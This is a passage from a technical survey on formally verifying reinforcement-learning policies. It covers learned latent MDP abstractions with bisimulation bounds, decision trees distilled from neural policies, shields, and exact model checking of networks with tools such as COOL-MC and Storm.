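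## Learned latent models with bounds on the distance to the original system

A neural network can learn which states to group together, whereas Mosaic divides them with a fixed grid. Researchers can then measure how much error the learned grouping causes.

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) builds a model of this kind, the variational MDP. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) keeps the model's structure and guarantees but uses a different training method. Both methods start from a trained policy and a simulator with continuous states and unknown transition probabilities. They produce a finite MDP for a model checker to analyse and a new policy that can replace the network.

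### Training an encoder, a model and a policy together

The trained policy runs in its environment and generates transitions (s, a, r, s′), each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. From these the method learns three things:

- an encoder φ, a neural network that turns each continuous state into a short string of bits, the latent state
- a latent MDP, with transition probabilities P̄ and rewards R̄ for the latent states
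- a distilled policy π̄, which chooses actions from the latent state alone

Nine bits allow 512 latent states and 16 allow 65,536. Some of the bits copy the labels, such as "crashed", so a crashed car and a moving one never share a latent state. If the actions are continuous too, the method also learns a few latent actions and a function that turns each one into a real action.

In the 2021 version, each transition contributes to training in four ways:

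1. A decoder tries to reconstruct s′ from its bits, which pushes the encoder to keep information about the state.
2. π̄ should give a high probability to a, the action that the original policy took.
3. R̄ should predict r.
4. P̄ should give a high probability to the bits of s′, given the bits of s and the action.

Gradient descent adjusts all of these together, using numbers between 0 and 1 in place of bits until training is over.

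The distilled policy π̄ can then run in the real environment, where the encoder converts each state into bits and π̄ uses them to pick an action. It can also run in the latent MDP, where it induces a Markov chain that a model checker can analyse. The guarantees compare these two runs.

### Bisimulation distance

Two states are bisimilar if nobody could tell them apart by watching what happens from then on. They must have the same labels and rewards and, for each action, the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. This requirement is too strict for a learned model, since two states with crash probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0501 are not bisimilar.

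Bisimulation distance replaces the yes-or-no test with a number from 0 to 1. For a fixed policy π, the version based on labels is the unique solution of

d(s₁, s₂) = 1 if the labels of s₁ and s₂ differ

d(s₁, s₂) = γ · W(P_π(· | s₁), P_π(· | s₂)) otherwise

P_π(· | s) is the distribution of the next state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the first distribution into the second. W uses d as the distance between states, so the definition of d is recursive. The discount factor γ is below 1 and gives less weight to differences that appear later.

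Suppose two cars have the same label. The first crashes on the next step with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.07, and otherwise both reach the same safe state. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.02 of probability from "safe" to "crash". Those two states are at distance 1, so with γ = 0.99 the distance between the cars is 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02.

A second version uses rewards, adding (1 − γ) times the difference in reward to the γW term. In both versions, the distance equals the largest difference in value between the two states over a family of discounted properties. If the distance is small, the two states therefore have similar values for reaching a goal, avoiding a crash and many other requirements.

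Discounting multiplies the contribution of an event after t steps to the checked value by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 has a weight of 0.37. The discounted value approaches the ordinary probability only as γ approaches 1.

### Two losses for a single step

Nobody can compute this distance directly in an unknown continuous environment. In 2021, Delgrange and colleagues bounded it using two one-step errors:

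L_R = E |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = E TV(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

L_R is the reward loss and L_P the transition loss. φP(· | s, a) is the distribution of the next latent state obtained by taking the step in the real environment and encoding the result. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The losses are "local" because the averages E cover only the states and actions that occur when π̄ runs in the real environment, each weighted by how often it occurs.

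L_P measures errors in the transition probabilities, which Mosaic's label agreement does not. It also detects latent states that combine situations with different transition probabilities. Suppose half the visits to a latent state come from braking cars, which never crash on the next step, and half from approaching cars, which crash with probability 0.2. If the latent model assigns them all the average probability, 0.1, it is wrong by 0.1 for every car, so L_P = 0.1 however much data there is. Giving braking and approaching cars separate latent states would bring the loss to zero.

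### From one-step errors to a difference in value

Let D be the average difference between the real and the latent value of reaching some target, over the states that π̄ visits. Two things can cause a difference at a given state. The latent model may have the wrong probabilities for the next step, which contributes at most L_P on average because values lie between 0 and 1. The values at the next state may also differ already, which contributes D again, because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one. Both effects come one step later and are discounted once:

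D ≤ γ · (L_P + D), and so D ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ)

The same expression bounds the average label-based bisimulation distance between a state and its latent state. For total discounted reward, the bound is (L_R + γ · K · L_P) / (1 − γ), where K limits how much values can vary across the latent MDP.

The argument requires three assumptions. First, the environment must be ergodic, meaning that any policy settles into a single long-run pattern of state visits. Tasks that restart after each episode satisfy this. Second, the encoder must preserve the labels, and copying them into the bits ensures that it does. Third, the reward bound requires rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, which can usually be achieved by rescaling.

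The bound is nine times L_P when γ = 0.9 and 99 times L_P when γ = 0.99. For the mixed cell's loss of 0.1, the bounds would be 0.9 and 9.9. The bound of 9.9 is uninformative because two values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

### How many samples the losses need

To estimate L_R, run π̄ in the real environment for T steps and average the errors in reward. For L_P, take 1 minus the probability that P̄ gave to the latent state that actually came next, and average that. Both estimates are within ε of the quantities they estimate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

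T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which gives T = ln(800) / 0.0002, or 33,424 steps. A simulator can produce these quickly. However, with γ = 0.99 the bound also multiplies the sampling error by 99, so an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes 0.99 in the bound on the value. Determining that bound to within 0.01 requires a loss estimate accurate to about 0.0001, which takes about 330 million steps.

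The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, whose standard form assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so a single long run may need more steps than the formula gives.

A bigger problem is that the transition estimate converges to an upper bound on L_P, not to L_P itself. This bound stays high whenever the latent model's transitions are random, even if their probabilities are exactly right. For example, if a latent state leads to two others with probability 0.5 each, and the model has both probabilities right, L_P is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

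The estimate is 0.18 in the mixed cell. Separating the braking cars from the approaching ones lowers L_P from 0.1 to 0 but lowers the estimate only to 0.16, because whether an approaching car crashes is still random. A high estimate is therefore weak evidence that the model is bad. But it also can't support a useful guarantee, and models that compute nontrivial probabilities are random by design.

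### What went wrong in variational training

Training with the 2021 objective can get stuck in a wrong solution known as posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every state the same bits. The latent model can then predict the next latent state perfectly, because there is only one, and this satisfies the fourth part of the objective. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, training on uniformly sampled transitions left only two latent states in use.

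Preventing collapse took three measures. The weight on predicting latent states started at zero and rose gradually. A bonus, which later faded out, encouraged the encoder to use all its codes. Transitions with rarely used codes or high losses were sampled more often. These measures made training slow and hard to tune. On CartPole, roughly the first 400,000 training steps only spread states over the codes.

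The model also predicted each bit of the next state independently. Delgrange and colleagues show the resulting error with a small chain. From the start, it reaches the goal (code 100) with probability 1/2 and each of two unsafe states (codes 010 and 011) with probability 1/4. If the bits are independent, the best-fitting probabilities that each bit is 1 are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, in order. The probability of reaching the goal is then 3/16 instead of 1/2, and codes that mean both "goal" and "unsafe" get a total probability of 1/4. The researchers therefore had to discard the learned transition probabilities and count transitions over 200,000 new steps to check the quality of their 2021 models.

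Finally, training minimised a substitute for the transition loss L_P that was based on Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of the difference between distributions). A better training score therefore did not guarantee a smaller L_P.

### The Wasserstein objective

The 2023 version compares two streams of transitions, one from the original policy in the real environment and the other from the distilled policy in the latent MDP, decoded back into real states and actions. It minimises

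reconstruction error + L_R + β · (W_steady + L_P)

The reconstruction error is the distance of the decoded states and actions from the real ones. W_steady is the Wasserstein distance between the latent transitions that the original and distilled policies produce in the long run, so reducing it makes the distilled policy imitate the original. β sets the balance between the terms. Two additional networks estimate the Wasserstein terms by learning to tell the distributions apart, with a limit on how steeply their outputs may change.

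The losses from the bound are now part of the objective, and collapse did not occur in the experiments. The new model also generates the bits of the next state one at a time, each depending on the earlier ones. In the small chain, once the goal bit is 1, the model can set the unsafe bit to 0 with probability 1.

The training data comes from the original policy, so the losses are averages over the states that policy visits, but the bound needs averages over the states the distilled policy visits. A slightly different action may take the distilled policy to a state the original never visited, where the encoder and the latent model have had no training. The 2021 paper suggests training the original policy from random starting states. It also suggests mixing in actions from the distilled policy, half the time at first and then less and less. The final losses have to come from fresh runs of the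 distilled policy.

### Results on five control tasks

Both papers use five standard benchmarks from OpenAI. The 2023 paper checks one failure property for each.

| Environment | State variables | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | The cart or the pole leaves its safe range |
| MountainCar | 2 | The episode ends before the car reaches the goal |
| Acrobot | 6 | The episode ends before the two-link arm reaches the goal |
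| LunarLander | 8 | The episode ends before the craft is on the ground with its motors off |
| Pendulum | 3 | The episode ends with the pendulum outside its safe angles |

In the 2021 results, the reward loss was low everywhere and the estimated transition loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The next table gives the 2023 results at γ = 0.99. The return gap is the difference between the average discounted reward over real runs and the discounted reward computed in the latent MDP. The failure value is the discounted probability of failure in the latent MDP.

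| Environment | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Return gap | Failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 3.71 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 2.84 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 4.33 | 0.035 |

None of these transition losses gives a useful bound. Even with the smallest, 0.131 for LunarLander, the bound only guarantees that the real failure value is within 13 of the computed 0.070. The loss would have to be below about 0.01 to exclude any possible value. In 2021, Delgrange and colleagues described the losses themselves as upper bounds on the bisimulation distance and the difference in value. By their formula, this is true only for γ up to 0.5, where an event ten steps away counts for at most about a thousandth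 of its weight.

The return gap is better evidence that the models are good. With rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, discounted returns range from −50 to 50, so even the largest gap is under 5% of the range. But the gap is measured, not guaranteed, and it concerns total reward, so a model could predict the average return well and still be wrong about rare failures. Comparing the computed failure values with failures counted in the simulator would be a more direct test.

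The discount also makes the failure values easy to misread. In three of the tasks, the policy fails by running out of time, which can happen only at the end of an episode. If an episode lasts 500 steps, a policy that fails every time has a failure value of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Acrobot's 0.002 therefore does not mean that the policy fails in 0.2% of episodes.

In both papers, the distilled policies eventually match the originals' returns, averaged over 30 episodes. Some of the 2023 policies earn higher returns than the originals. Delgrange and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which makes the policy act alike in states that behave alike, as the original network does not always do. Thirty episodes are too few to assess safety, though, because a policy that crashes in 0.5% of episodes has an 86% chance of completing 30 without a crash.

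The Wasserstein version distilled policies up to ten times faster. The CartPole model in the table took 120,000 steps in total, less than a third of the number the variational version used just to prepare its codes. When the distilled policies performed comparably, the Wasserstein version's losses were similar to the variational version's or better. Policies very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, remained hard to distil.

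### Deploying the distilled policy

The guarantees cover the distilled policy run through the encoder but, as with Lexpop and the system of Carr and colleagues, do not cover the original network.

If π̄ replaces the network, it only has to perform well enough and need not choose the same actions as the original. The encoder is still a neural network, but it needs no separate proof because any harmful grouping of states increases the losses measured on real runs. The remaining source of error is the difference between the latent MDP and the real environment under π̄. The earlier two systems avoid this error by using a known POMDP.

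Switching to π̄ introduces a new controller, so earlier tests of the original don't apply to it. The losses also come from a simulator, so they hold for a real vehicle only if the simulator is accurate.

Neither paper uses counterexamples to repair a policy, but their existing components could support it. The model checker could identify latent states with a high risk of failure, and the decoder could turn them into real states from which to start new training runs. The retrained policy would then need new loss measurements.

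### Composing policies for a larger task

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) drops the distillation step. Its algorithm, WAE-DQN, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy directly on latent states while it trains the encoder and the latent MDP, so there is no original network to imitate. A later version of the paper is titled *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*.

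They use it for an agent that has to cross a building full of moving adversaries. Each room measures 20 by 20 cells. The agent learns four policies, one for leaving a room in each direction, and reuses them in every room, so nine rooms require four policies instead of 36. A planner then solves a small MDP whose states record which room the agent has entered and from where. The MDP's transition probabilities are the discounted chances, computed in the latent models, that each policy gets the agent out safely.

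The paper also gives a bound for the start of an episode, which is usually what matters, instead of an average over all states:

|real value − latent value| ≤ N · L_P / (1 − γ)

N is the average length of an episode. With episodes of 200 steps and γ = 0.99, this multiplies the loss by 20,000. The estimated losses of the four policies were between 0.48 and 0.78.

Combining rooms adds another factor, because the planner may send the agent into a room from different positions than in training. This factor includes the largest ratio between the entry probabilities under the planner and those in training, raised to the power of the number of states. With 10,000 states, a ratio of 1.01 raised to that power is about 10⁴³.

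The table compares the planner's predictions with simulated runs.

| Rooms | Lives | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The success rates on the smaller maps are an achievement, since ordinary deep reinforcement learning did not find a policy that reached the target even with nine rooms. But the predictions are poor. They are too high in every row, by a factor of about 40 in two rows and over 700 in the last, although Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones.

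The latent model seems to underestimate how long the trip takes. In the second row, a value of 0.434 would mean that the agent arrives within about 83 steps even if it always succeeded, but the observed figures suggest that trips typically take over 400 steps.

### How far retraining can go before the bound fails

In a repair loop, the latent model describes the old policy, but the designer wants to know about the new one. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the value bound to this case. If the new policy stays close enough to the old one, losses measured under the old policy still bound the error for the new one.

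"Close enough" means that retraining may raise the probability of any action only by a factor below 1/γ, and lower it only by a similar margin. With γ = 0.99, each probability must stay within about 1% of its old value, so a probability of 0.5 can rise to about 0.505. The repairs of Carr and colleagues can be far larger. In the earlier example, the linear program cuts the probability of going left from 1 to 1/3. Under this theorem, a repair of that size would need many small updates, with new data after each one.

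The limit exists because a model can be badly wrong in regions that the old policy rarely visited. In one example from Delgrange and colleagues, the model assigns a reward of 20 to a region where the true rewards are negative. This error barely affects the average loss because the old policy almost never enters the region, but a policy optimised in the model goes directly there.

The paper also addresses a weakness in the earlier guarantees. The 2021 and 2023 papers bound the difference between any two states that share a code, but their bounds divide by the probability of visiting each state. In a continuous space, that probability is usually zero, so the bound is undefined. The new bound holds for most, not all, pairs of visited states.

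The resulting algorithm, DeepSPI, did better overall than the standard PPO algorithm on 57 Atari games and learned more accurate transition models than an earlier method with the same losses. However, it discourages large policy changes without forbidding them. Its latent states are also continuous, so a standard probabilistic model checker cannot enumerate them.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls training first and verifying afterwards unsatisfactory, and describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static. In the proposed system, a verifier would run throughout training, reject risky updates and direct exploration to places where the model is unreliable. For example, a delivery robot might discover a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe only because the robot has never encountered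 a forklift there. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had more data. A language model would also write PRISM programs for unfamiliar surroundings and revise them using the verifier's counterexamples. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and has not built the system.

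## Decision trees distilled from neural policies

A decision tree chooses an action by testing the state one condition at a time. A small tree for a car might be:

```
distance < 20 m?
  yes: closing speed > 3 m/s?
         yes: brake
         no:  hold speed
  no:  accelerate
```

Each endpoint, or leaf, gives an action. Like the controllers that Lexpop extracts, a distilled tree replaces only the network and leaves the environment model separate. If tree(s) is the action at the leaf that state s leads to, and T contains the transition probabilities of the environment's MDP, the induced Markov chain is

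P(s, s′) = T(s′ | s, tree(s))

The tree and T can be updated separately, the tree when the network is retrained and T when the road gets icier. A plain tree has no memory, unlike Lexpop's controllers, so it suits networks that act on the current state alone.

Most methods grow the tree with CART, an algorithm from 1984. At each node, CART picks the test that makes the actions within the two resulting groups of states as uniform as possible. The tests usually compare one variable with a constant, so approximating a rule such as "brake if the distance is less than twice the speed" takes many tests.

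In a fruit-picking game described in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), the tree for a policy computed by Storm had 15 layers because the available tests did not suit the game and the policy contained arbitrary choices that followed no compact pattern. Getting a small tree required both adding tests for which fruit was most plentiful and searching for a policy that a small tree could represent. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) shrank a tree for an MDP with 1.5 million states by 90% and lost only 1% of the optimal performance.

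### Choosing the training states

Like the distilled policies of Delgrange and colleagues, a tree may reach states that the network never visited. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the latest tree (or the network, in the first round) and record the states it visits.
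2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Resample the data so that states where a wrong action costs more appear more often.
4. Train a new tree with CART.

At the end, VIPER returns the best tree from any round. An older method, DAgger, also labels the states that the learner visits, but it treats all mistakes alike. VIPER's weight for a state is

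V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the expected total reward from following the network from s onward. On an empty road, every action might be worth about 100, so the weight is close to zero. Just behind a braking truck, braking might be worth 100 and accelerating 0, which gives a weight of 100.

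Bastani and colleagues use a small MDP to show that how often a policy agrees with the best policy can be a poor guide to its reward. A policy that differs from the best one only at the turn-off to the goal earns no reward, while one that differs in almost every state earns nearly the maximum.

VIPER's weights measure lost reward, so a crash that reduces the reward only slightly gets little weight. When a network provides no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. A state then gets a high weight if the network assigns one action a much higher probability than another, whether or not a mistake there is dangerous. For a requirement that limits crashes, the crash probabilities from a model checker might be better weights, but Bastani and colleagues do not try them.

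### What Bastani and colleagues proved

On Pong, with the state given as positions and speeds instead of images, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that got the full score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Bastani and colleagues then computed how far the state could change before the tree's action changed, which took under 2.9 seconds per state. For a network trained on the same variables, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

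"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also verifies a decision tree that plays a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. Each leaf of the tree fixes the action, and the ball and paddle then follow linear equations, so the Z3 solver can check all the starting states at once. The proof establishes that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the controller never loses.

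Z3 first found a counterexample in the extracted tree, which had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 trials. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the counterexample was real for the tree but spurious for the network. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by hand, adding a test at the top that selects a safer action in the affected region. Unlike retraining a network, this changes behaviour only in that region. Making the paddle longer also worked. Z3 proved each version correct in under five seconds.

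For cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a tree with a single test earned the full reward. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the network nor its tree was stable in the stricter sense that the pole settles upright, so to prove stability, the researchers distilled a tree from a conventional controller instead.

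The toy game and the cart-pole model are deterministic, and the proofs show that failure is impossible from a given set of starting states. None of them computes a probability of failure.

### Finding many traces

Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, use trees to search for particular behaviours of a network. Their network drives a taxi on a 10×10 grid with three waiting passengers, each of whom reappears in a random cell after being collected. The system has almost 100 million states. They fit trees to the network's choices over 1,000 episodes but, unlike VIPER, do not run the trees to collect more data. In 1,000 steps, the network collected 159 passengers on average, a single tree of depth 10 collected 147, and a forest of five shallower trees that vote on each action collected 154.

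They then apply bounded model checking, which writes "there is a run of this length with this property" as a formula and gives it to a solver. The formula contains a copy of the forest for every step. With a forest of five trees, Z3 took less than half a second on average to find each run of six to nine steps in which the taxi first collects a passenger who is not the closest. Between 77% and 90% of these runs also occurred when the researchers replaced the forest with the network. When the formula contained the network itself, a search for a run of two steps timed out after 20 minutes.

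Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used the traces to find runs in which the taxi hit a wall or drove in a loop without collecting anyone. Neither failure had appeared in numerous simulations. They also used the traces to gather 1,200 examples of which passenger the taxi collects first, and fitted a tree of depth at most four to explain how the network prioritizes passengers. They suggest that traces could guide further training, but they do not retrain the network.

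The traces have no probabilities, because the formula lets the solver choose where each passenger reappears. A run that depends on two passengers reappearing in particular cells has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from its starting state. Collecting many such runs from the same start and adding up their probabilities would give a counterexample of the kind Han and colleagues define.

A failed search proves nothing about the network, because the network may act differently from the forest. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest addressing this with trees whose leaves contain sets of actions that always include the network's choice. In a random environment, such a tree would produce an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and the highest crash probability in that MDP would be an upper bound on the network's crash probability. They leave the construction of these trees to future work.

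They also use the tree to build a new controller that must visit a petrol station at least every 30 steps and otherwise takes the tree's recommended action as often as possible. This controller collected 122 passengers on average. The approach avoids retraining the network, but only the new controller is correct.

### Converting the network exactly

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, remove the difference between tree and network altogether. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and choose the action with the highest output. Once it is fixed which neurons are positive, every output is a linear function of the state. The construction therefore works as follows:

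1. If a neuron can be either positive or not among the states that reach a node, split the node on that neuron's sign.
2. When all the signs are fixed, split wherever different actions could still have the highest output.
3. When only one action remains, make the node a leaf.

The algorithm uses linear programs to detect impossible branches and leaves them out. For example, suppose a network outputs 0.001, 0 and max(x, 0) for its three actions. The tree first tests whether x is positive and, if so, whether x exceeds 0.001. It chooses action 3 if both hold and action 1 otherwise. Chang and colleagues call the result a soft decision tree because each test uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, but the tree always follows a single path.

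Their bound on the number of nodes is polynomial in the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs and layers. With four inputs and two hidden layers, doubling both widths multiplies the bound by 2⁸, or 256. With 14 inputs, the factor is 2²⁸, about 270 million. The bound also doubles with each additional action. All the networks in the experiments were small, and each took less than a minute to convert.

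Verification with the trees was up to 21 times faster on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole when the method computed the reachable states one or two steps at a time and enclosed them in a rectangle. When Chang and colleagues encoded a whole run in one formula, verifying the MountainCar tree took more than 60,000 seconds for runs longer than 64 steps. The equivalent network reached that limit at 38 steps, and every CartPole controller reached it at ten.

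That MountainCar tree had only three leaves, so the size of the controller was not the obstacle. Three leaves allow up to 3⁶⁴ sequences of choices over 64 steps, and the solver has to rule out the bad ones across a continuous range of starting positions. In a finite model, the states come from the environment, so the taxi problem has almost 100 million states whether a large network or a three-leaf tree drives the taxi. A tree that matches the network exactly also induces the same chain, and a program can build that chain by querying the network directly.

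### A probabilistic check on drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses distilled trees in probabilistic verification. The original networks control teams of drones that exchange messages while looking for three targets on a 20×20 grid. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests. Trees that used only the raw observations matched 78.2% of the network's actions, and adding computed quantities, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 97.9%.

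PRISM cannot handle the joint model of a whole team, so Farooq and Iqbal check two drones at a time and replace the others with a statistical model fitted to 1,000 recorded runs. They then add up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide), over all pairs i, j

For five drones, this took 52 minutes and gave a collision probability of 0.3%, below the 1% limit. Sixteen of the 18 requirements held. The networks themselves had a collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 simulated episodes.

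The sum is an upper limit only if the probabilities for the pairs are right. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in the statistical model could add up to 1.68 percentage points for seven drones, and conclude that the total would stay below 1%. But their estimate for seven drones is 0.41%, so the total could reach 2.09%. Their results also contradict each other. With three targets and a limit of 200 steps, "at least three captured" and "all captured" are the same event, yet they count the first as meeting its minimum of 70% and report 43.8% for the second.

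The simulation is better evidence about the collision limit than the model checking. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.3%, and it tests the networks themselves. The chain could still help with repair because it gives a collision probability from every state, but Farooq and Iqbal do not extract counterexamples or retrain.

### Learning from small models

Large MDPs are often enlarged versions of small ones, with more participants or a longer deadline. In *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) solve one or a few small versions with Storm, pool the optimal actions for all reachable states, and fit one tree to them. The tree then controls the large version. Carr and colleagues similarly trained a network on a small grid and used it on a larger one. Azeem and colleagues don't distill a neural controller,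 because their tree is learned from a model checker's optimal policy.

The induced chain is easier to solve than the large MDP. When the aim is to maximise a probability, the chain's value is a guaranteed lower bound on the highest achievable probability. If the chain is also too large to solve, simulation gives an estimate of its value with a statistical margin of error.

The trees were close to optimal in 13 of 21 cases. The table shows some successes and failures.

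| Problem | Aim | Version | Storm's optimum | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers: eating | maximise | 21 philosophers | 1 | 1 |
| Dining philosophers: eating | maximise | 34 philosophers | out of time or memory | 1 |
| Shared network: some station succeeds | minimise | 5 stations | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Shared network: all stations succeed | maximise | 5 stations | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Pac-Man: crash | minimise | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.87 |
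| Mars rovers | maximise | x = 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

A tree learned from two or three stations has no tests for the fourth and fifth. This is harmless if the requirement concerns only one station, but getting every message through depends on all of them. In Pac-Man, a policy for surviving a few steps may lead into a trap later. For the rovers, x changes the transition probabilities but is not part of the state, so the tree's decisions cannot depend on it.

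*Counterexample-Guided Policy Improvement for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to repair such trees. The method would simulate the large version, look for runs that reach a bad state or get stuck in a loop, try other actions there in local simulations, and add the better ones to the training data. It would then update the tree and repeat. The work is ongoing and has no experiments.

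The proposal covers only requirements that must hold with probability 1, for which Azeem and colleagues argue that a single trace proves a violation. A trace does prove one if it enters a state with no path to the goal. A trace that loops is weaker evidence, because a random event may eventually take the system out of the loop. Azeem and colleagues exclude other probabilities because, they argue, judging a policy would require the optimal value of the large model. For a fixed limit such as 0.5%, however, solving the chain would be enough.

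### Using trees to explain a shield

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a neural network still controls the system, and the decision trees explain a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions. A probabilistic model checker computes the risk of each action in an MDP of the environment. This risk is the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and then always takes the safest one available. The shield allows only actions whose risk is within a chosen limit. If there are none, it allows the safest action.

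A single decision tree for a shield can be too large to read, so Rieder and colleagues split it into several smaller trees. One tree sorts states by how dangerous they are, and the others show which actions the shield allows in each group. For a three-lane highway where the car can change speed, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries, and a single tree for it has 555 nodes. The tree that sorts the states has 57 nodes, and the action trees have 45 on average. All of these trees reproduce the shield exactly, so they avoid the errors of trees that imitate a network.

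To explain why the shield blocks an action, they build a counterexample from the most probable runs to a violation, much as Han and colleagues do. In a grid world with slippery ice, the counterexample for moving north from one cell contains runs with a total probability of 0.08, which exceeds the limit of 0.075.

The shield overrides the network without repairing it. It also limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole run. An agent that keeps walking beside a hole may take a small permitted risk at every step, and these risks add up. A limit of zero, which Rieder and colleagues use for the highway, avoids this accumulation. With any higher limit, a requirement such as P≤0.005(◇crash) needs a separate check of the network and shield together.

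## Checking the network itself, without a distilled surrogate

If the environment is a known finite MDP, a program can run the network on each state to get its action and build the induced Markov chain without a surrogate. If there are too many states for that, or infinitely many, other methods bound the network's possible outputs over groups of states. Both approaches give results about the network itself, so distillation, which introduces errors, is justified only where neither works.

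### Querying the network in every reachable state

COOL-MC, the tool that Gross used to study the upkeep of three ageing bridges, builds the chain as follows:

1. Start from the initial state and ask the network for its action.
2. Look up where that action can lead in the MDP, and add those states to the chain with their probabilities.
3. Repeat for each new state, but stop at states that already decide the requirement, such as a crash.

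Storm then checks the chain. There is no imitation error. COOL-MC does not analyze the network's internals, so a larger network only makes each query slower. The network in the bridge study has four hidden layers of 512 neurons each.

Each year, this network takes as input the date, the remaining budget and the condition of each bridge, rated from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). For each bridge it chooses between no work, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units. The budget is 10 units every four years, and the plan covers 20 years.

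| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in the chain | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 51.1 |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 20.1 |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 6.5 |
| The budget runs out | 0.000001 | 27,033 | 56.6 |

The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The largest chain in the table has under a fifth of the states and less than half a percent of the transitions, because it has one joint action per state instead of up to 63.

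Storm could also solve the full MDP, and it found a policy under which a bridge never fails. An engineer with this model could therefore deploy that policy instead of the network. Querying the network is more useful when the full MDP is too large to solve but the part that the network reaches is small enough. Gross stresses that the deterioration rates are invented, so the 3.55% does not describe real bridges.

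An exact check can test explanations of the network's behaviour. Gross changed the date in the network's input so that it always fell in the last four years of the plan, then rebuilt the chain. The failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. The network had learned to neglect the bridges near the end, because failures after year 20 are not penalised. In a similar test, rounding the condition of the first bridge to three levels left the failure probability almost unchanged.

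Gross proposes a cycle of training, checking, explaining and then changing the reward or the network, but does not run it. The chain could also support more direct repair. Storm can compute the failure probability from each state in the chain, so retraining could start from the critical states, as in the system of Carr and colleagues. These states would be spurious only if the environment model was wrong.

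COOL-MC needs a known MDP with discrete states and actions, and a network without memory. That rules out the recurrent networks in Carr and colleagues' work and in Lexpop, and systems like Mosaic's that exist only as simulators. When these requirements are met, a distilled tree may be easier to read than the network, but it doesn't improve the check.

If the network picks an action that the budget does not allow, the simulator takes the first allowed action in a fixed order. The computed probabilities hold for the network combined with this rule, so a real deployment would need the same rule.

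### Networks that choose actions at random

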